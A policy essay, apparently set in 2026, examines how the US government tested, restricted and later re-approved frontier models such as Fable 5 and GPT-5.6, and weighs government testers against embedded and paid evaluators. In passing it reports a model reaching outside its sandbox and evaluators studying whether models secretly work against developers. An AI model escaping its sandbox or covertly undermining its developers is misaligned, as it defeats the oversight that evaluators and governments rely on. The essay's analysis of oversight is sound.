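On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

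According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. David Sacks gave the government's side on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He called the export controls a reluctant last resort and denied that they were related to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

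Other motives may have contributed to the ban. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company after the government asked. If the NSA was mainly worried about who had Mythos, a better test result for Fable's safeguards might not have prevented the ban.

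### An old law and a new kind of export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not name a military-intelligence use.

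It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, and never receives the model's weights or source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company can extract part of the technology by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. According to the Harvard essay, that is a stretch, because the bureau's rules say that potential access alone is not a release.

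In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needed to build a cyber weapon. But he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters did not work. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

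On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the legal question open until the government imposes similar controls again.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter imposing the ban had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

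### What Anthropic disputed, and how the ban ended

Anthropic complied and argued that the finding was minor. It tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

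Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

These replies show that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about how much more someone could have got from Fable by using the same technique for longer. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the company had a great deal to gain from that conclusion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access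 instead of dismissing it.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary coding.

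According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the ban harder to explain, because Kessler pointed to CAISI as the source of the department's assessments, and CAISI had apparently approved of the safeguards whose failure prompted the letter. CAISI may have tested them only after the ban, or officials may have believed that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. Either way, CAISI's findings do not seem to have settled the decision.

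Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order whose testing provisions were not to be read as authorizing preclearance. In return for approval, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its engineers, and a large allocation of computing power.

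The offer should improve the government's testing, and Anthropic might have made it anyway. But Anthropic made it while its best products were under government control, so it is poor evidence of what companies will volunteer when they are free to refuse.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

Before launching GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI showed government officials its plans and the models' abilities. The officials asked the company to start with a small release. On 26 June, it opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said officials supported a wider release soon if the extra testing raised no concerns.

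OpenAI objected in the launch announcement, saying it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend networks. Network defenders have the strongest case. While a model that is good at finding flaws is restricted, only the chosen companies can use it to repair their software. The restriction also keeps the model from attackers, so it helps most when the chosen companies make software that many others use.

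OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His remark is one of the few public signs in 2026 that government testing led to changes in a model before general release. But he was talking about officials who could restrict his next product, and his remark doesn't show what the changes were or whether OpenAI would have made them without the government.

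The two sides described the end of the preview differently. A person familiar with the process said the Commerce Department had approved the wider release after further testing, according to an Axios story cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. A White House official rejected that account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

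The official was probably right about the law, and no government order to OpenAI is publicly known. But OpenAI agreed to the preview two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic. By mid-July the government was also approving the companies' lists of trusted partners. It did so through the Gold Eagle programme, as Constantin (2026) calls it in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In those circumstances a request has much of the force of an order, but a company can't appeal against it.

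### Whether passing a test protects a company

Two governments tested Fable 5 before its release, and the American one knew the release date, yet the model stayed on the market for only three days. The testing therefore gave Anthropic no reliable protection. GPT-5.6 fared better, at least in that OpenAI's customers did not lose a product they relied on. But two releases are too few to show that OpenAI's approach was safer, and Anthropic had also talked to the government before its launch.

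A complete guarantee would be unreasonable because testers examine one version of a model with the attacks they can think of, and someone may later find a better one. A government that learned of a truly dangerous jailbreak should be able to act on it, whatever its testers had concluded earlier. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

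A company that has cooperated could fairly expect a chance to answer. In June that would have meant seeing the evidence in writing, having a few days to reply unless an attack was under way, and knowing how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawal. The settlement provides none of this. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserves the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

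As a partial answer, Anthropic has proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on ease of discovery, since Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

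So the companies and the government will need a rule for combining the scores. It should give most weight to what the attacker gains. An easy way to get something harmless poses little danger, and a ban based on ease alone would apply to nearly every model. Officials would also need to accept the scale in advance, because one that only companies had agreed to would not have prevented Lutnick's letter.

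The administration has hinted that cooperating gives companies some protection. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route set by the June order. That threatens companies that refuse testing without promising anything to those that accept it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June directive could make companies less open with the government about their models, Nolan reported.

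Hiding things from government testers would not have helped Anthropic, because the damaging report came from another company, Amazon. The larger risk is that such reports will become rarer. Anthropic depends on outsiders to find flaws in its models, and a researcher who has seen every customer lose a product because of a report may hesitate to report the next flaw. A company may also hesitate to disclose a flaw in its own model.

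### What the public can check

In June 2026, CAISI reportedly stopped publishing reports on its evaluations. The public learned from Anthropic that CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards. Companies have much more reason to share favourable findings than unfavourable ones, so people who rely on them for the government's findings will probably get too favourable a picture.

The rules for testing are also secret. By September the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September, along with the allegation that the framework could be used to hide manipulation and corruption. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in the autumn the National Cyber Director's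 office wrote to the group that it would not release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from a published test which kinds of attack the NSA fears most or can already carry out. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold without making it much safer. If a test found an unpatched flaw in widely used software, publishing the result would help attackers.

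Those reasons apply to test questions, thresholds and live findings, but much less to the procedure. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing how many days officials have to respond, who chooses trusted partners when the government and a company disagree, or whether a company can challenge a result. Companies that were not part of the discussions need that information. The government could publish the procedure and put the rest in a classified annex.

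*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar comparison with Europe. The European Commission can also demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers, whereas the American threshold is not public. RUSI adds that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone. A company in trouble with the government, as Anthropic was, then has the least power to resist bad terms. Publishing the rules would help even if none of them changed, because a company could see when officials were asking more of it than of its rivals.

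The public would still have to take classified results on trust. Members of Congress with security clearances could examine a sample of them, including some on which the government decided not to act. That would at least show whether officials applied the same threshold to different companies.

### Who the testers answer to

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, as the centre was by then called, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *AP sources* (2026), the AP story as published by PBS News, describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. That independence was always limited, since the centre works for a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and Lutnick had already shown in June how closely testing and export controls could work together.

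An informal line to the White House still matters. Three of the centre's senior officials were reportedly due to move under the science adviser and the national cyber director, whose offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The cyber director's office also made the request about AISI and refused to give Protect Democracy the documents. If the move went ahead, the people who test a model would report to people who decide who gets it and what the public is told about it.

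The argument for bringing them closer is sensible. In June, officials went from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, and testers who worked with the White House could have quickly told those officials whether the jailbreak was serious. A department acting alone can also make mistakes that other agencies would have caught. On this view, the Fable ban shows that the testers had too little influence.

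But closeness gives testers influence only if they can report unwelcome results. An official who wants to restrict a company's model, or to clear a favoured company's model, can more easily press for a suitable result when the testers answer to that official informally. An informal arrangement also leaves less of a record for Congress or a court to examine. Nobody has reported that CAISI changed a finding under pressure, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had, especially if it no longer publishes its reports.

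Companies have reason to care about this even if they trust the present administration, because a CAISSI report that finds a model safe is useful to a bank or a foreign government only if CAISSI could have reported that it was unsafe. AISI is also part of a government department, but it has published unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra and an account of its own accident, which is some evidence that it will report bad news.

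CAISI could protect itself without leaving the Commerce Department by recording and dating each finding before anyone decides what to do about the model, then releasing an unclassified summary a few months later. In the Fable case, that record would show whether CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter. Neither Kessler's evidence to Congress nor Anthropic's account makes this clear.

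## Who bears the work of testing, and ways to reduce it

Keeping dated records and publishing summaries takes staff time, and CAISI, the American centre, has little to spare. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A poorly funded tester can burden companies more than a well-funded one, because it works slowly, repeats what others have done and reports findings of little use. OpenAI seems to agree, since by August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

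### What each side pays for

The main burden on a company is probably the time testing takes from engineers who know the model. They have to supply versions, answer questions and report bugs, as OpenAI's staff did for METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They may also be preparing the launch at the same time. Security staff have to vet testers and watch their accounts, and lawyers have to negotiate terms and read draft reports.

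Strict terms protect a company's secrets but add to the legal work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Apollo Research agreed in November not to publish anything based on talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Somebody at OpenAI will have to check any such claim that Apollo can't establish independently.

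The computing costs of testing vary widely. At the median prices for AISI's Zero Energy range, 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 and 11 runs with GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. OpenAI's 700,000 chip-hours of searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. None of these figures includes salaries, so the full cost of a test is much higher.

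Governments do most of the work of designing their tests. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range and already needs a harder one. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, take longer to assess. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, said that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but now have to read every step to find out whether it made a serious mistake on the way. Governments also need specialists in weapons and cyber attacks, and a secure place for them to work.

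Developers and testers can divide these costs in different ways. When Anthropic was trying to get Fable 5 back on the market in June, it offered the US government computing power and help from engineers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, arranged a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment and that OpenAI is covering the computing, devices and workspace, but it does not say how much any of these cost.

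### Eight times the budget

If CAISSI's budget is an eighth of AISI's, AISI has roughly $80 million a year. AISI has about 250 staff, so that is $320,000 per person, including computing and all other expenses. At the same rate, CAISSI could support about 31 people. The comparison understates American spending because testers from other agencies, which have their own budgets, take part in CAISSI's work.

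CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The director's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director as well. Around April, Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the centre. By October a White House official was complaining of coordination problems with Lutnick's department, CNA reported.

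The June executive order added to companies' confusion about which officials they had to satisfy before a launch. Some officials thought it assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Staff shortages cause delays when several models arrive together. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. If a centre with one team had received all three on the same day and needed ten working days to test each, the last result would have arrived after six weeks, which is longer than the review window in the June order. Three teams would have finished in two weeks without shortening any of the tests.

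Testers duplicate work when they can't use each other's results. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A foreign government that doesn't receive them privately therefore has good reason to run similar tests itself, and the model's developer has to support those too.

Inaccurate findings also waste time. METR caught the faulty tasks in its Codex-Max tests, but a busier team might have reported some of the failures on them as limits of the model. If a faulty test had instead exaggerated a danger, OpenAI's engineers might have spent days disproving the result.

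AISI's bigger budget didn't prevent its accident in July, but AISI had enough people to investigate what went wrong and rebuild its test environment in about two months.

### Testing only the big jumps

Governments could reduce everyone's work by testing only models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Companies would not have to go through a full test for each minor update, and testers could spend more days on the models that matter most. David Sacks read the June order as limiting testing in this way, and AISI's director appealed to a similar idea when he played down the loss of Mythos 5.1.

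However, a series of small improvements can add up to a large one that goes untested. Suppose a government tests any model that scores at least five points higher on some index than the company's previous release. A company that releases four models, each three points better than the last, would gain 12 points without a test. The government can avoid this by comparing each release with the last model it tested. The second release would then be six points ahead and trigger a test.

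A rule that requires testing only when capability jumps would still miss changes in behaviour. A capability score would not have predicted that Mythos 5.1 would reach outside its sandbox so much more often than Opus 5.5. It also would not show that a company had weakened a safeguard.

If the company measures the jump in capability, the government is relying on the company's own tests to decide whether to test at all. A short automated screening of every model would be safer, and the Zero Energy prices suggest that the computing need not cost much. A large rise in capability, an unexpected change in behaviour or a major change to the safeguards could then trigger full tests.

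### Shared tests and standing access

Duplication between governments is easier to cut. As a made-up example, suppose that supporting one government's test takes a company 20 days of engineers' time, 12 of them on preparation that would be the same for any government. Three separate tests would take 60 days. If the three governments shared the preparation but ran their own tests, the company would need 36 days. If two of them accepted the third's result, it would need 20.

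The American and British institutes worked together on testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Accepting another government's result saves more work than testing jointly, but it gives up the second opinion, which was valuable when AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra differed from OpenAI's. Two governments that use the same tasks will also tend to miss the same things.

A government could accept most of a partner's results and rerun a random sample. If 5 of a partner's 100 results were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the mistakes 68% of the time, and a sample of 40 would do so 93% of the time. Testers would have to repeat some tasks several times, because a model can pass once and fail the next time even when nobody has made a mistake.

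Sharing works only if both governments are allowed to see the material. The United States is unlikely to give every ally its classified cyber measurements, and after the White House's September request about AISI, allies can't count on getting the models in time. Joint tests of unclassified subjects would avoid the classification problem, but allies might still get the models too late.

Standing access would let the same vetted testers use each new model under terms already agreed with the developer, which would reduce vetting, legal negotiation and set-up. METR spent six days of its short Codex-Max test waiting for OpenAI's most important answers. Under standing access, testers could know most of the background before a model arrived. They could also start earlier, so that fewer tests fell in the same fortnight.

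Even with permanent access to half a dozen companies, CAISSI might have too few staff to make much use of it. Testers who see the same engineers every week may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating some of the team would help but would require more vetting.

Reviewers can also save effort by checking a company's tests instead of repeating them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists such methodology reviews alongside independent evaluations and direct probing by subject experts. A reviewer can find a badly designed test without running it again, but the review may miss a danger that the company never thought to look for.

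### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Private evaluators are taking on part of the work. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

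Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture describes both investments more broadly as money for "AI safety", so it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion alone would be $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

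On 15 October Anthropic announced that six independent evaluators from METR had started working inside the company. They have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, privileged communications with lawyers or, normally, the design of the models. Anthropic can require METR to redact material in a few categories fixed in advance, but it cannot veto a report. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly.

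These are strong terms, but embedding also burdens METR, which has to keep the six embedded staff apart even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and in September it was discussing using its own funds for the work at Anthropic. Anthropic supplies the desks and access, and METR's funders would pay for the staff.

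### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI moved more slowly. Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, the company announced a plan that named no partner and set no terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

In October it fired three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and an embedded evaluator depends on what employees say.

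On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table's details come from Transluce, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
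| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the internal activity of models | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

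Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and choose which of its staff they speak to.

Screening visitors for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but choosing whom they may interview is harder to defend, because managers might not pick the most useful witness. Transluce's right to describe these limits partly makes up for them. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

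Short visits limit private evaluators as much as government ones. When METR and another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers', Mother Jones reported.

### Auditors by the end of the year

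The White House included private auditing in its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The voluntary, page-long text commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of safeguards. The first is internal controls that monitor models during training and use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and are meant to stop models from hacking. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work, the third is an external auditor, and the fourth is a review by the company's board. None of the layers depends on a government tester.

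Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due the same day, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standards to audit against for the first few weeks.

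ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But a six-week pilot may not amount to hiring an auditor to monitor safety. The companies may end up deciding such questions themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's task force on AI, may let them set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

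The accord may add to companies' work without replacing any of it. A company that hires an auditor under the accord still has to deal with CAISSI, the June order and the European code of practice. Companies following the code are already expected to use qualified independent evaluators, so one evaluator could perhaps serve both the EU and the US government if officials agreed on what it should examine. Sharing an evaluator would reduce duplication more than another voluntary promise would.

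### What a paid auditor can't replace

An auditor that depends on the company it examines has a reason to please it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that many AI evaluators are small enough to become dependent on a single customer.

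Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. Constantin notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in September that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard, although nobody has shown that it has softened a finding.

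METR avoids the bias that payment could cause, but Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Government testers could also be biased, since CAISI's staff may have to please the White House.

The need for classified information is the clearest limit on private auditors. A company can pay a firm to test whether its model can break into a network, but it can't give that firm the government's secret knowledge of weapons and attacks. A government could clear a private firm to run tests that use this knowledge, but the firm would then be doing the government's work, and the government would have to choose and supervise it.

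Government testers are also easier to hold accountable than auditors. Members of Parliament can question the minister responsible for AISI, even if they don't always get an answer. An auditor is accountable mainly under its contract, which the company may be able to end, or to narrow the next time. In the United States this advantage is mostly theoretical at the moment, because METR is free to publish its findings about Anthropic while CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

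Government testers can also compare companies by giving every model the same test. OpenAI's four assessors cover different subjects under different terms, and METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, so even excellent reports from them may not show which company's model is more dangerous. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that government can compare models, run classified tests and spot-check the auditors' work.

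Paid auditors can do much of the remaining work. Because they work inside a company, they are better placed than government testers to watch training, review the company's own tests and check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, so the comparison supports embedding government staff at least as much as it supports embedding paid auditors.

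Pooled funding would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. After a brewery boiler exploded in Germany in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded a shared inspection association, which grew into the TÜV system of safety testing. AI companies could jointly fund private evaluators in the same way, or Congress could charge the companies a levy to fund CAISI. Raising the centre's budget to match AISI's would cost about $70 million more a year. Divided among the accord's six signatories, that is less than $12 million each, or about 6% of what Anthropic expects to invest annually in its partnership with Accenture. The levy would have to be compulsory so that a company could not stop paying after a report it disliked.
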